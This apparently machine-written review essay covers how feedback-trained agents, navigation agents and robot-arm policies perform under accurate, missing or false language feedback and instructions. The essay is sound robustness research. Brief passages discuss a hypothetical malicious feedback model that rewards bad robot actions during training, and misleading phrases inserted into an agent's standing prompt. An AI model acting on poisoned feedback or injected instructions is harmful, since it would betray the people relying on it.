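In Messenger, agents trained only on hindsight templates or only on foresight templates did worse than the no-language agent, even when given accurate feedback. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the gap between training and test. The agents had learned from four templates with blanks for names and directions, but were tested on feedback from GPT-4, which phrased things freely and mixed praise, criticism and advice in one sentence. Agents trained on varied wording instead of fixed templates beat the no-language agent, even with hindsight alone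 or foresight alone.

This can happen because the language model is fixed. It gives a new paraphrase a vector that is close to the original sentence's but not identical. A network trained on very few sentences has not had to learn to treat nearby vectors alike, so its response to the paraphrase can be close to arbitrary. The no-language agent was also unusually strong in Messenger, possibly because it had a manual and thousands of logs to learn from, which left less room for feedback to improve performance and more room for it to do harm.

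An appendix to the preprint (a section of the main text in the conference version) measures the effect of the test language in HomeGrid. Each agent was tested twice, once with the kind of language it had trained on and once with GPT-4's feedback. For the no-language agent, the language from training was an empty string.

| Trained with | Score with familiar language | Score with GPT-4's feedback |
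|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.235 | 0.212 |
| Hindsight templates | 0.260 | 0.246 |
| Foresight templates | 0.305 | 0.262 |
| Both, fixed templates | 0.325 | 0.285 |
| Both, varied wording | 0.472 | 0.442 |

All five agents did worse with GPT-4's feedback. The agent trained on foresight templates lost 14% of its score and the one trained on varied wording lost 6%. The conditions differ in more than wording, since GPT-4 also leaves things out and sometimes gives no feedback.

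The first row is perhaps the most surprising, because accurate feedback lowered the no-language agent's score by about 10% even though the agent had never learned to use messages. Its network has a language input that held the same empty string throughout training, so any other text there is a disturbance. The gap of 0.023 is small enough to be noise, but in a Messenger test, feedback also lowered the score of an agent pre-trained without it. That agent learned a new task from 20 examples and scored 0.323 when neither the examples nor the test had feedback, and 0.270 when both did.

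Varied wording does more than prepare the agent for GPT-4's style. In the last row, where each agent is tested in familiar language, the agent trained with varied wording scores 0.472, against 0.325 for the one trained with fixed templates. Xi and colleagues think that varied language improves the agent's understanding of the task. Another possible explanation is that the network learns to use the images more, because 70 versions of a sentence are harder to link to an action from 100 logs than one fixed sentence is. If so, varied wording also makes an agent less dependent on messages.

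### Empty and disturbed feedback

Xi and colleagues tested the agent trained on both kinds of feedback in varied wording, first with no feedback at any step and then, in a separate condition, with the disturbed mixture at every step. They built the disturbed messages from the reworded templates, so the wording was familiar and only the content was bad.

The results appear as a bar chart without numerical values, with a dotted line for the no-language agent. When it received no messages, the agent did as well as the no-language agent or better. This is evidence against one worry about training on perfect hints, that a network that can copy its messages never learns to use its other inputs.

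Xi and colleagues describe the disturbed condition in different ways. In the preprint, they write in the caption that the agents "still outperform" the no-language agent, but in the text they call the two "comparable". In the conference version, they write that performance "does not drop below" the baseline, and in the caption they call the feedback "adversarial". "Adversarial" is too strong, because nobody chose the messages to do as much damage as possible.

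The difference between "outperform" and "comparable" may be smaller than the test can detect. With 500 independent episodes per condition and success rates near 40%, the standard error of the difference between two agents' success rates is about three percentage points. It is larger if the five runs reuse the same 100 layouts and the agents aren't compared layout by layout.

On the most favourable reading, bad feedback only reduces the agent to the level of the no-language agent in all four environments. Even then, the average score would fall by about a third, from about 58 to about 38, and the agent would lose everything it had gained from training with language. In HomeGrid, the score would fall by roughly half, from 0.442 to about 0.22.

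Training with feedback is then worthwhile at any reliability above zero, because the agent scores 20 points more than the no-language agent when feedback is good and no worse when it is bad. Whether to switch the channel off depends on the missing scores for silence. If the agent scored 45 with silence (an invented figure), 38 with disturbed feedback and 58 with accurate feedback, the operator would do better to switch the channel off whenever fewer than 35% of episodes have accurate feedback.

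### How much the comparison can bear

Xi and colleagues don't specify which of two scores the dotted line shows for the agent trained without language. In the main experiments, they gave GPT-4's feedback to every agent, including this one, which scored 0.212 in HomeGrid with the feedback and 0.235 without it. The second score is the fair baseline, since nobody would deploy a no-language agent and then give it feedback. An agent that scored 0.22 under disturbed feedback would be above the line if the line is at 0.212, but below it if the line is at 0.235.

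The no-language baseline in HomeGrid is also low. The agent learned from 100 logs and scored 0.235, while a finished task earns at least 1. An agent that only matches that score under disturbed feedback isn't robust in the ordinary sense. With more logs, the no-language agent would probably improve, and the same score under disturbed feedback could then fall below the baseline.

The tests with corrupted feedback covered only the agent trained on varied wording. The agents trained on fixed templates are more likely to over-rely on feedback, since a short list of recurring sentences is easiest to copy, and the Messenger tests had already shown how badly these agents can react to new language. Many developers would build something closer to the template agents, because templates take little effort to write. The good result without feedback may not carry over to such agents.

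Xi and colleagues also don't report what share of the disturbed messages was misleading, so the harmless messages may account for much of the good result. Other researchers may be able to test redundant, irrelevant and misleading messages separately, because the study's material is partly public. The Situated Language and Embodied Dialogue Lab's *Teachable_RL* (2024) repository holds the HomeGrid and ALFWorld files, and the lab later added a MetaWorld checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained network).

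Another possible explanation for the mild effect of false messages is that the agent doesn't follow true ones very well either. Foresight messages are based on the expert's next action, and in ALFWorld they state it directly ("Take {action} in the next step", with the blank filled in). An agent that obeyed such messages would finish nearly every task, yet the best agent averages 58%. Perfect obedience wouldn't give a perfect score, because GPT-4 leaves out some of the advice and many HomeGrid hints only name a room, but 58% is still far below a perfect score.

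A small experiment in HomeGrid supports the same conclusion. Xi and colleagues brought two agents to the same position, forced a mistake, and measured how well each one matched the expert afterwards across 500 runs. After a step in the wrong direction, the no-language agent scored 37.6% and the agent trained on hindsight templates scored 46.2%. After an attempt to open a bin the wrong way, they scored 23.5% and 24.8%. So even when the template agent had just been told it was going the wrong way, it failed to correct itself more than half the time. The agent trained on varied wording may use feedback better. But if it also follows messages only loosely, some of its resistance to false feedback comes from weak use of feedback in general, and an agent that used feedback better might be easier to mislead.

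### A later test with a harsher result

*FOSSIL*, a 2025 study of agents in a grid world, examines a similar question with a similar kind of network, though it isn't a replication. McCallum and colleagues trained the agents on images with hindsight feedback only. The agents whose performance collapsed when the feedback was random or missing were those trained with language alone.

They also replaced each message with a random sentence or with lorem ipsum (meaningless Latin filler text), keeping the timing of the real feedback. Which of the two the agents received made little difference. This suggests that the harm came from losing the real messages or from receiving unfamiliar input, and had little to do with what the new sentences meant.

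One agent kept 70% to 80% of its original performance, much more than the others. It received numerical rewards along with the language, and during training it also had to predict the next feedback message. Neither addition helped by itself. McCallum and colleagues attribute the effect to the agent's ability to anticipate feedback, with the rewards as context. The rewards probably stayed accurate during the test, so this agent could also rely on a signal that the language-only agents lacked.

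The apparent contradiction between the two studies may come from their different baselines. "Collapse" is measured against the agent's own earlier score, while "comparable" is measured against a separate no-language agent. On one set of pick-up and placement tasks, McCallum and colleagues report success rates of 68.0% for an agent with language feedback and 15.1% for one without. If bad feedback cut the first agent's success rate to 15%, the agent would have lost more than three quarters of its performance but would still count as comparable to the no-language agent by Xi and colleagues' standard.

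### Did noisy logs teach the agent to be careful?

Noise in the training data might explain why the agent of Xi and colleagues coped as well as it did. They put 10% to 20% random noise into the actions of each log, because agents need to see mistakes to learn to recover from them. The foresight message names the expert's action, but the network has to predict the logged action, which differs after a random mistake. So the message was always true but an imperfect guide to the right answer in training, which may have taught the network not to copy it blindly. This is an inference that Xi and colleagues didn't test.

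The noise makes copying the named action a less reliable way to predict the logged one. If 15 of every 100 logged actions are random, the network does best to give the named action a probability of about 85% rather than 100%. The weight it puts on a message is then finite, so other evidence could in principle outweigh it.

But the noise does not train the network to use that other evidence. For example, the message may be "press the pedal" and the image may show a pedal, while the logged robot wanders off at random. Nothing in the image predicts that it will wander off, so a network that checks the image makes as many errors as one that only reads the message. Checking the image would reduce errors if the messages were sometimes false and the logged actions were right. In this data the messages were true and the logged actions were sometimes wrong, so the agent could learn that robots are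 unreliable without learning that advice can be false.

The available comparisons don't support the idea either. For ALFWorld, Xi and colleagues used the expert itself to produce the logs, apparently without added noise, and still report no drop below the baseline. McCallum and colleagues trained their grid-world agents on much noisier logs. In about two thirds of them, a random action replaced the planned one with a probability of 50% or 75%, yet the language-only agents still collapsed. With hindsight feedback, noise may even increase reliance on language, because the network learns from the comments which logged actions were mistakes.

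It seems more likely that the agent learned from the noise how to recover from mistakes. After a random wrong turn in the log, the expert finds its way back, so the network has trained on the kind of position that a false hint would lead to. An agent trained this way could follow a false message without noticing anything wrong and still finish the task. Caution and recovery would look the same in the final scores, and only the agent's first action after a false message could distinguish them.

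## Agents that use feedback in training and act without it

A developer who expects the messages to stop at test time can give the agent feedback only during training. Xi and colleagues' agent suggests that this is possible, since without messages it did at least about as well as an agent trained without them. But the plan is worthwhile only if the agent keeps some of the benefit of feedback and so does better than an agent that never had it.

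The scores defined earlier can show how much it keeps. With A for accurate feedback, W for withheld feedback and N for the separate agent without language,

A − N = (W − N) + (A − W)

The first difference, W − N, is a training benefit, which remains when the messages stop. The second, A − W, is a steering benefit, which lasts only while the agent receives them. The invented Robot 1 had a training benefit of 20 tasks and a steering benefit of 15. Robot 2, which waits for hints, had a training benefit of −30 and a steering benefit of 65.

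Whether an agent needs feedback at test time depends largely on where the developer puts it during training. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of language as a learning signal, describes two options. The developer can keep a critique in the model's input, in which case the model learns what to do given a critique and something has to fill that input at test time. Or the developer can use the critique only to obtain a better example for the model to imitate, so the model never sees the critique.

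### Comments on random play

The Feedback Decision Transformer, which McCallum and colleagues built for *Is Feedback All You Need?*, keeps the comments in the input. They tested it in BabyAI, a grid world with tasks such as "put a yellow ball next to the green box", using four single-room levels and four mazes. The training logs came from a program that moves at random and included failed episodes. There were 1,280 episodes for each single-room level and 12,800 for each maze.

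McCallum and colleagues call comments on failed actions "rule feedback" ("You can't pick up the wall") and comments on progress "task feedback". One baseline agent gets only the goal instruction, and another gets only the return-to-go. A feedback-only agent gets just the comments, and the remaining agents get comments plus either the instruction or the return-to-go. The score is the share of subgoals completed. At test time, each agent with a feedback input gets either real comments or the constant random vector described earlier.

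The table gives differences in percentage points on new layouts of a familiar kind, averaged over the eight levels. The last column is the sum of the other two.

| Inputs in training | Placeholder, against baseline (W − N) | Change with real comments (A − W) | Real comments, against baseline (A − N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and rule feedback | +5.62 | −9.99 | −4.37 |
| Goal and task feedback | −1.34 | +4.23 | +2.89 |
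| Goal and both | +4.28 | −7.20 | −2.92 |
| Return and rule feedback | +1.88 | −0.22 | +1.66 |
| Return and task feedback | +3.79 | −3.59 | +0.20 |
| Return and both | +2.64 | −1.15 | +1.49 |
| Feedback only (against the goal baseline) | +4.96 | −2.34 | +2.62 |

Six of the seven agents did worse when true comments replaced a meaningless placeholder vector. McCallum and colleagues observe that true comments helped mainly where performance was otherwise poor. In a single room with several objects, the agent with goal and task feedback scored 13.29 points below its baseline with the placeholder, and true comments raised its score by 18.76 points. In the easiest level, a room with one object, true comments lowered the feedback-only agent's score by 18.75 points.

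They suspect a shift in the distribution of messages. A random walker presumably bumps into walls and grabs at empty space often, while a better agent does so less and receives a different mix of comments. The placeholder is unfamiliar too, but it is constant, so it can't push the agent in different directions at different steps. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) uses a more natural placeholder. It trains a language model on responses paired with feedback, then conditions the model on positive feedback when generating, much as a user gives a Decision Transformer a high return.

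Part of the pattern may be a statistical artefact. W enters the first two columns with opposite signs, so an agent that scored well by luck in the placeholder test seems to have gained more from training, and less from real comments, than it did. Luck matters because McCallum and colleagues ran only 128 test episodes per level. On a task with one subgoal, a difference of 2.34 points is three episodes.

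It is also unclear what these agents could have learned. A program that moves at random doesn't use the goal, the picture or any earlier comment, so in principle a network that imitates it well also moves at random, unless it is given the return-to-go, which marks the actions that worked. This would explain why the goal-only baseline was weak enough for the feedback-only agent to beat it. But with the placeholder, the feedback-only agent receives only pictures and a constant vector, so it has no information about which ball to fetch. Its lead of 4.96 points more likely comes from a general habit, such as approaching objects, or from chance, than from knowledge of the tasks.

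### Comments on corrected mistakes

In the *FOSSIL* logs, a planner recovers from each random mistake, so the comments help predict the next action. After "You can't move forward here as the door in front of you is closed", the next planned action is to open the door, and a network can learn that connection. McCallum and colleagues also added negative comments for picking up the wrong object. Their network has about 90 million parameters and takes the whole episode as input, with each comment represented as one vector.

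Some of the agents also learned to predict the next comment, so that they could use their predictions when nobody commented. The table shows success rates for agents that were trained on the same mixture of good and flawed logs and received accurate comments at test time.

| Test | No feedback | Language feedback | Language feedback and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combinations of colour and shape | 15.1 | 68.0 | 69.7 |
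| Goal locations absent from training | 2.8 | 13.8 | 14.6 |
| Longer chains of instructions | 44.4 | 59.1 | 66.1 |
| More complex mazes | 75.1 | 80.9 | 79.2 |
| Average of all six tests | 39.1 | 62.8 | 64.1 |

The average gain of about 24 points compares A with N, but W is needed to measure whether agents keep that gain when feedback stops. The language-only agents collapsed without comments, which suggests that most of what they gained from feedback was steering rather than learning.

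For agents trained without comments, replacing two thirds of the perfect logs with flawed ones lowered the score on new colours and shapes from 16.9% to 15.1%, whereas agents trained with comments benefited from the same flawed logs. The comments evidently helped the network distinguish actions worth copying from mistakes, but it couldn't apply what it had learned once the comments stopped.

One possible reason is that a lack of feedback carries information in these logs. The network's feedback input is blank at every step that triggered no comment, so a blank means that the agent neither completed a subgoal nor made a notable mistake. If the test without feedback uses the same blank, it is closer to misleading feedback than to no feedback, because an agent that picks up the right key gets the signal that used to mean it had not picked it up.

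Without comments, the agent with both numerical rewards and the prediction task still finished roughly 50% to 55% of its tasks, compared with 15% for the agent without feedback. But the rewards may have replaced much of the lost information, because they come from the same events as the comments. The agent gets a share of the final reward for each subgoal and loses 0.01 for each action that has no effect. Rewards without the prediction task gave no such protection, so perhaps predicting comments taught the network to use the rewards in place of the comments.

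The agents could also have come to depend on feedback so much that they picked up objects just to hear whether they were the right ones. McCallum and colleagues tested this by ending the episode as a failure whenever an agent picked up a wrong object. The agents trained with feedback did about as well as before, while the agent trained on the same logs without feedback fell to 65% of its earlier performance.

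### Feedback that selects what to imitate

In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) use feedback to select the policy's training data and never give it to the policy as input. They first train a policy to imitate demonstrations and let it attempt some tasks. A program turns what the policy sees into text, and GPT-4 reads the attempts in stretches of 20 steps and lists the steps that helped. They then train a smaller model, the language feedback model, on these lists to judge whether a single action was productive. The policy attempts more tasks, the feedback model picks out the productive actions, and the policy trains on those actions and the original demonstrations.

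At test time the policy reads the goal instruction and a description of its recent steps. It cannot take comments as input, so W is its only score.

Zhong and colleagues used ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (a text simulation of simple experiments) and Touchdown, in which the agent follows written directions through street photographs of Manhattan. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Training data for the policy | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
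|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 62.6 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
| Plus actions that GPT-4 suggested | 56.0 | 39.0 | 58.0 |
| Plus actions that the feedback model approved | 64.1 | 47.1 | 59.7 |
| The same, after one round of practice in the test environments | 74.6 | 49.3 | 62.8 |

The training benefit is between 1.3 and 2.2 points without practice in the test environments, and between 3.5 and 12.0 points with it. The standard deviations over three training runs are at most 1.1 points, so even the small gains are probably real. Most of the improvement came from practice in the test environments, where the feedback model judged the policy's attempts before the test, so "without feedback" here means without feedback during the test.

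In the second row, GPT-4 completed only 1% to 3% of the tasks when it acted by itself. When it told the policy what to do next, the policy got worse in two of the three environments, but its judgements of actions already taken helped in all three. ScienceWorld offers about 1,900 plausible actions at a typical step, and recognizing a useful one is much easier than finding it. So the extra information in foresight feedback is of little use if the adviser is too weak to get it right.

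### From the test to the training data

An attacker can't send this policy a false correction, because it has no input for corrections. The attacker can still give it a false goal or put misleading text in its observations, since it receives both the instruction and the scene as words. The missing input also prevents a helpful person from correcting the policy. If somebody moves the recycling bin into the hall, the policy can only detect the change through its own observations.

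These agents are exposed to the risk of false feedback during training, and Zhong and colleagues report an accidental example. They replaced GPT-4 with Llama 2, a weaker model, and checked by hand a sample of the steps that each had labelled productive. GPT-4's labels were correct for 100% of the sampled steps in ALFWorld, 78% in ScienceWorld and 81% in Touchdown. Llama 2's were correct for 32%, 48% and 39%. Llama 2 tended to label opening and closing irrelevant cabinets as productive.

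A policy trained on Llama 2's judgements completed 56.0% of the ALFWorld tasks, 6.6 percentage points fewer than one trained on demonstrations alone. It scored 1.0 point below that baseline in Touchdown and 1.2 points above it in ScienceWorld. Bad feedback in training can therefore make an agent perform worse than no feedback at all. An operator can't fix this by switching off a feedback channel, because the effect of the false judgements is in the weights and remains in every copy until somebody retrains the policy.

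Still, 6.6 points is a modest loss when two thirds of the approvals were wrong. The demonstrations stayed in the training data, which must have helped. Also, the feedback model can approve only actions that the policy has already taken, so its errors can only reinforce mistakes the policy already makes.

This should also limit a deliberate attacker. Zhong and colleagues warn that a central supplier could distribute a malicious feedback model that approves bad behaviour and rejects good behaviour, though they didn't test one. Unlike an adviser that supplies the actions themselves, such a model couldn't teach a household robot to unlock the front door if the robot never does so during practice. But if the robot does it occasionally, the model can approve every instance, and each round of training may make the robot more likely to do it again.

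Moving feedback into training gives developers weeks to inspect it, rather than the second before a robot acts on a correction. Zhong and colleagues built a version of the feedback model that gives a reason for each judgement, and it agreed with GPT-4 almost as well as the version without reasons. A reviewer can read the reasons before the policy trains on the actions, although a malicious supplier would presumably make the reasons sound good.

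### When feedback teaches and when it steers

An agent seems to learn a task from feedback when training requires it to produce the better action from the inputs it will have when acting without feedback. If the feedback is also an input during training, the agent may learn to rely on it rather than on the other inputs.

Language models show the same thing. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trains a model that answers, receives feedback and answers again. One of its methods adds distillation, which trains the model to give the improved answer before it receives any feedback. On logic puzzles, training with feedback but without distillation made no significant difference to the first answer, even when the feedback was a full written critique.

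Fuller feedback can also make distillation less effective. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026), it lowered the success rate of one self-distillation method from 30.4% to 22.5% on simulated retail customer-service tasks. A plausible explanation is that the improved answers depended on details found only in the feedback, which a model can't learn to produce from the question alone.

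A model can also learn to supply the feedback itself. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains a language model to predict its teacher's critiques, and reports that the model can then correct itself by generating the critiques in the teacher's place. The *FOSSIL* agents also learned to predict comments, but McCallum and colleagues use the predictions only to compute the training loss, not as input to the agent. The agent therefore can't respond to the comments it predicts, which may be why prediction alone didn't help when the real comments stopped.

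Some feedback can only guide an agent during a task, because its content doesn't exist until the task is under way. *RoboThink* (2026) tests a robot policy in simulation when the robot's motion drifts from its commands. A separate reasoning model, the adviser, detects the drift and describes it to the policy. These messages hurt the performance of a policy that had not trained with them. Once the policy had trained with them, its success under drift rose with the adviser's accuracy (a correlation of 0.96 across ten advisers), so a more accurate adviser improved the same policy without retraining. When there was no drift, false alarms contributed to a 0.07 drop in the success rate.

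A household robot could learn in training how pedals and lids work, and would then need no messages about them. It would still have to find out about later changes, such as somebody moving the bin, either by searching or from messages, which could be lies.

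## Robots and navigation agents given blank or wrong instructions

An agent that can work without feedback still needs a goal, which usually comes from a written instruction. Researchers have blanked, reworded and falsified these instructions for navigation agents, which follow a described route through a building, and for robot arms. With three wrong words in the instruction, a leading navigation agent of 2024 succeeded almost a third less often. Many robot arms carry on with a familiar task regardless of the instruction, which can make them look robust.

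### Wrong turns and wrong rooms

A navigation agent might receive the sentence "Leave the bathroom, turn right at the clock and stop by the bed." This sentence gives the agent both a goal and guidance on how to reach it. The agent sees the building through a camera and can move forward, turn left, turn right or stop.

In *Mind the Error! Detection and Localization of Instruction Errors in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Taioli, Rosa and colleagues (2024) altered route instructions in R2R-CE, a benchmark that uses scans of real buildings. To imitate the mistakes people make when describing a route from memory, they replaced a direction with its opposite, a room with one that is often next to it, or an object with one that is often in the same room. They then ran BEVBert, the leading agent at the time, on the correct and altered versions of the same instructions. A run succeeded if the agent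 stopped within three metres of the target.

| Error | Wrong words per instruction | Relative loss of success | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction ("left" for "right") | 1 | 18.6% | 0.58 |
| Room ("bathroom" for "bedroom") | 1 | 6.7% | 0.80 |
| Object ("sofa" for "chair") | 1 | 8.5% | 0.74 |
| Room and object | 2 | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Direction, room and object | 3 | 30.6% | 0.94 |

The published success rates seem to be averages over correct and altered instructions. If so, three errors reduced BEVBert's success rate from about 61% to about 43%.

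A wrong room name probably does less damage than a wrong direction, because the rest of the sentence still describes the right place. An agent told to enter the "bathroom" and wait by the bed can still look for the bed. A wrong turn takes the agent away from all the later landmarks. In one example, the agent turns left instead of right and stops in the wrong place. It never passes the big clock mentioned in its instruction, but it does not act on this sign that something is wrong.

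Taioli and colleagues also trained a separate network to detect errors by comparing the instruction with what the agent had seen. The last column of the table gives the probability that this detector scores a random faulty instruction as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance level. Direction errors were the most harmful single errors and the hardest to detect. The detector runs only after the agent has finished navigating, which is too late to correct its route. A follow-up, *I2EDL* (2024), runs the check during navigation and asks the user about words that may be wrong.

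Earlier agents differed in how much they used direction words. *Which way is `right'?* (2023) reports that VLN-BERT succeeded on 55.9% of routes with the original instructions, 55.6% when "left" and "right" were altered, and 30.2% with no instruction. In *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents* (2023), HAMT responded strongly to direction words. An instruction to turn left raised its probability of going left by 0.38, and an instruction to turn right raised its probability of going right by 0.44. The two results may be compatible, because a full route description contains landmarks that can make "left" redundant, while the HAMT test examined steps where the agent needed the direction word to choose which way to go.

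More recent agents build on large vision-language models, which process images and text together. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) deleted words from the instructions or replaced them with their opposites, then measured how far the planned path moved. All four agents were sensitive to the instructions as well as the images, but a shift in the planned path doesn't show how many routes an agent would fail.

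In *NavTrust*, Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) test three agents with five kinds of altered instruction. They change the tone, capitalize important words, hide minor words, put misleading phrases before the instruction, or insert such phrases into the model's standing prompt. Only the last two are misleading, so an average over all five would have the same weakness as the "disturbed feedback" of Xi and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues also tried countermeasures, including a language model that cleans up the instruction before the agent receives it, and saw improved robustness on a real mobile robot.

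General-purpose language models have since become much better at ordinary route-following. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026) reports 79, 81 and 84 successes in three runs of 100 routes, and *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) reports 82 of 100 for a run with Claude Opus 5.5. The losses in the table above therefore come from earlier, weaker agents. A stronger agent might notice the missing clock, or it might follow the wrong turn more faithfully. There is some reason to expect the second, because in 11 of its 18 failures Opus 5.5 chose the most conspicuous match for a phrase, such as an open door, and never went back to try another. An agent that doesn't correct its own misreadings may also fail to recover from errors in its instructions.

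### Robot arms that ignore the sentence

A vision-language-action policy is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. Developers usually train one on data from many robots, then fine-tune it (train it further) on demonstrations of the target tasks. Most of the tests use LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks with four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

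In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave ten policies reworded instructions that were longer, described objects indirectly or required more reasoning. Success rates fell by an average of 25.3 percentage points, the second-smallest loss among seven kinds of disturbance. The open-source policy OpenVLA dropped from 76.5% to 26.8%, and its faster successor, OpenVLA-OFT, from 97.1% to 81.5%. π0 dropped from 94.2% to 61.0%. Changing the camera position did far more damage, reducing π0 to 15.8%.

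To test whether the small loss meant that OpenVLA-OFT understands rewording well, Fei and colleagues removed the instruction altogether. On the Object suite, where the arm puts a grocery item into a basket, success hardly changed. When they asked for a different item in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the arm usually went for the original item. In a similar case from *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the instruction was a random string of letters, and the arm still fetched the salad dressing with nearly the same movements as before.

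High scores on reworded instructions are therefore hard to interpret. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a policy called ABot-M0 scored 83.9% on the reworded tasks of LIBERO-Plus, but cautions that its comparison doesn't demonstrate an understanding of all language variations. A high score may also be due to another component of the system. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a high-level planner handles the rewording, and the network that moves the arm never receives it.

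### Two scenes and two tasks

A household robot learns at a kitchen counter and a hall table, each holding a bottle and a tin. The instruction is always "Fetch the bottle" in the kitchen and "Fetch the tin" in the hall. At least three policies fit this training perfectly. The first chooses an object based only on the room. The second uses only the instruction and guesses if it is blank. The third follows the instruction when it names an object and otherwise fetches the usual object for that room.

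| Test | Room only | Words only | Words, or room if blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual instruction | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Blank instruction, usual object wanted | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Instructions swapped, success means the object now named | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Instructions swapped, success means the usual object | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The blank test can't distinguish the room-only policy from the sensible one in the last column. If a policy succeeds as often with a blank instruction as with a normal one, it can infer the task from the scene, which may be useful when the owner leaves an instruction unfinished. But if it completes the usual task just as often when the instruction names a different one, it isn't doing what its owner asked. This is the instruction insensitivity defined earlier. A benchmark that still counts the usual object as a success would give the room-only policy a perfect score for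 robustness.

The robot could also fail the swapped test because it lacks the skill, since it has never picked up a tin in the kitchen. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) therefore records whether the gripper touches the named object separately from whether the robot completes the task. A robot that touches the tin but then drops it still counts as having followed the instruction.

Training doesn't favour the sensible policy, because the room already predicts everything the sentence would add. *APT* (2026) gives a short derivation, which *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) had set out earlier. Let v be the image, ℓ the sentence and a the action, and let H measure uncertainty in bits. Then

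I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is how much the sentence reduces uncertainty about the action once the policy has the image. It can't exceed the uncertainty about the sentence given the image. In the kitchen that uncertainty is zero, so a policy that ignores language can reach the same training loss as one that uses it. If 2 in 100 kitchen instructions were for the tin, the sentence would provide at most 0.14 bits. If half were, it would provide up to 1 bit, and a policy that used only the image would fetch the wrong object half the time. Perfect feedback caused the reverse problem, because the network gained little from learning to use the image.

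The effect also appears in realistic training data. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained without instructions completed 44.6% of 24 simulated household tasks (N in the earlier notation), while the same design trained with them completed 47.8% (A). Few studies measure this no-language baseline for policies of this kind. The instructions in such data also vary little. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit that found fewer than 2% of the instructions in robot training datasets were linguistically unique.

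### The same policy with and without a choice of task

If this account is right, a policy should follow the instruction when the scene doesn't determine the task. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tests this by comparing LIBERO suites. In the Goal suite, one scene supports ten tasks, so only the instruction identifies the right one. In the Object suite, each task has its own arrangement of items, so the image is enough to identify it. The experiment replaces the correct instruction with one for another task that is possible in the same scene, or with blank text or gibberish.

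| Policy and suite | Swapped sentence: completes the named task | Swapped sentence: completes the scene's usual task | Unreadable sentence: completes the intended task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 97% | no usual task | 10–13% |
| π0.5, Goal | 97% | no usual task | 7–12% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 0–1% | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| π0.5, Object | 28% | 30% | 62–72% |

OpenVLA-OFT follows almost every swapped instruction in the Goal suite and almost none in the Object suite, so a test on the Object suite alone would wrongly suggest that robots ignore language in general. The low Goal scores in the last column don't reflect caution, because policies given an unreadable sentence still carried out a default task, such as turning on the stove, and scored only when that happened to be the intended one.

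*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds a similar gap after replacing every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". A version of π0 with an added steering method still completed 96.2% of the Object tasks but only 5.4% of the Goal tasks.

These comparisons are correlations across suites that also differ in other ways. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* therefore also tries to induce insensitivity directly. It fine-tunes OpenVLA on the Goal suite with a coloured square in the corner of every image, using a different colour for each task. The square predicts the task perfectly, so the policy could have stopped using the sentence. But when the square and the sentence disagreed, the policy followed the sentence in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares.

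The suggested explanation is that pretraining had already connected words to actions, so the network could use the sentence to reduce its training error before it learned what the squares meant. A policy can therefore ignore an instruction when another cue gives the same information, but it may not. Whether it does seems to depend on which cue the network can already use, and a familiar arrangement of groceries is probably much easier for it to use than an arbitrary colour code.

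### Sensitive to wording without following it

A policy that doesn't follow the instruction may still react to it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two policies that also learn to predict video, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. The table gives success rates on the Object suite. In the columns for random nouns and random sentences, success still means completing the original task.

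| Policy | Original instruction | Random nouns | Random sentence | Another item requested: puts it in the basket | Another item requested: delivers the original item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 96.6% | 64.9% | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5% | 94.4% | 52.8% | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM | 100.0% | 92.6% | 87.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6% | 83.4% | 49.2% | 1.3% | 84.4% |

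An unrelated sentence reduced GR00T's success by almost half, while a valid request for a different object hardly changed what it picked up. Its behaviour seems to depend more on whether the instruction looks familiar than on which object it names. As a result, users can't rely on the robot to pick up the object they ask for, and odd phrasing can still make it fail.

Jiang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of π0.5 and GR00T, and it identified the requested object almost perfectly. The networks therefore do encode which object was requested, but a developer who used such a classifier to check whether a robot had understood an instruction would be wrongly reassured.

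*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), which records where the gripper first closes, describes another way robots respond to an instruction without carrying it out. Policies of the π family went to where the named object had stood during training, even if it was now somewhere else. Told to "Fetch the tin", such a robot would reach for an empty spot on the counter. This habit might explain part of the 42% of Object episodes in which π0.5 completed neither the named task nor the usual one.

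The studies disagree about how strongly π0.5 tends to do the usual task. Jiang and colleagues found that it went for the original item in 86.5% of trials, far above the 30% task completion rate in the earlier table. The two figures measure different things, and the fine-tuned copies of the model may also differ. Each result therefore applies only to the copy tested and the demonstrations used to train it.

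### Requests that can't be carried out

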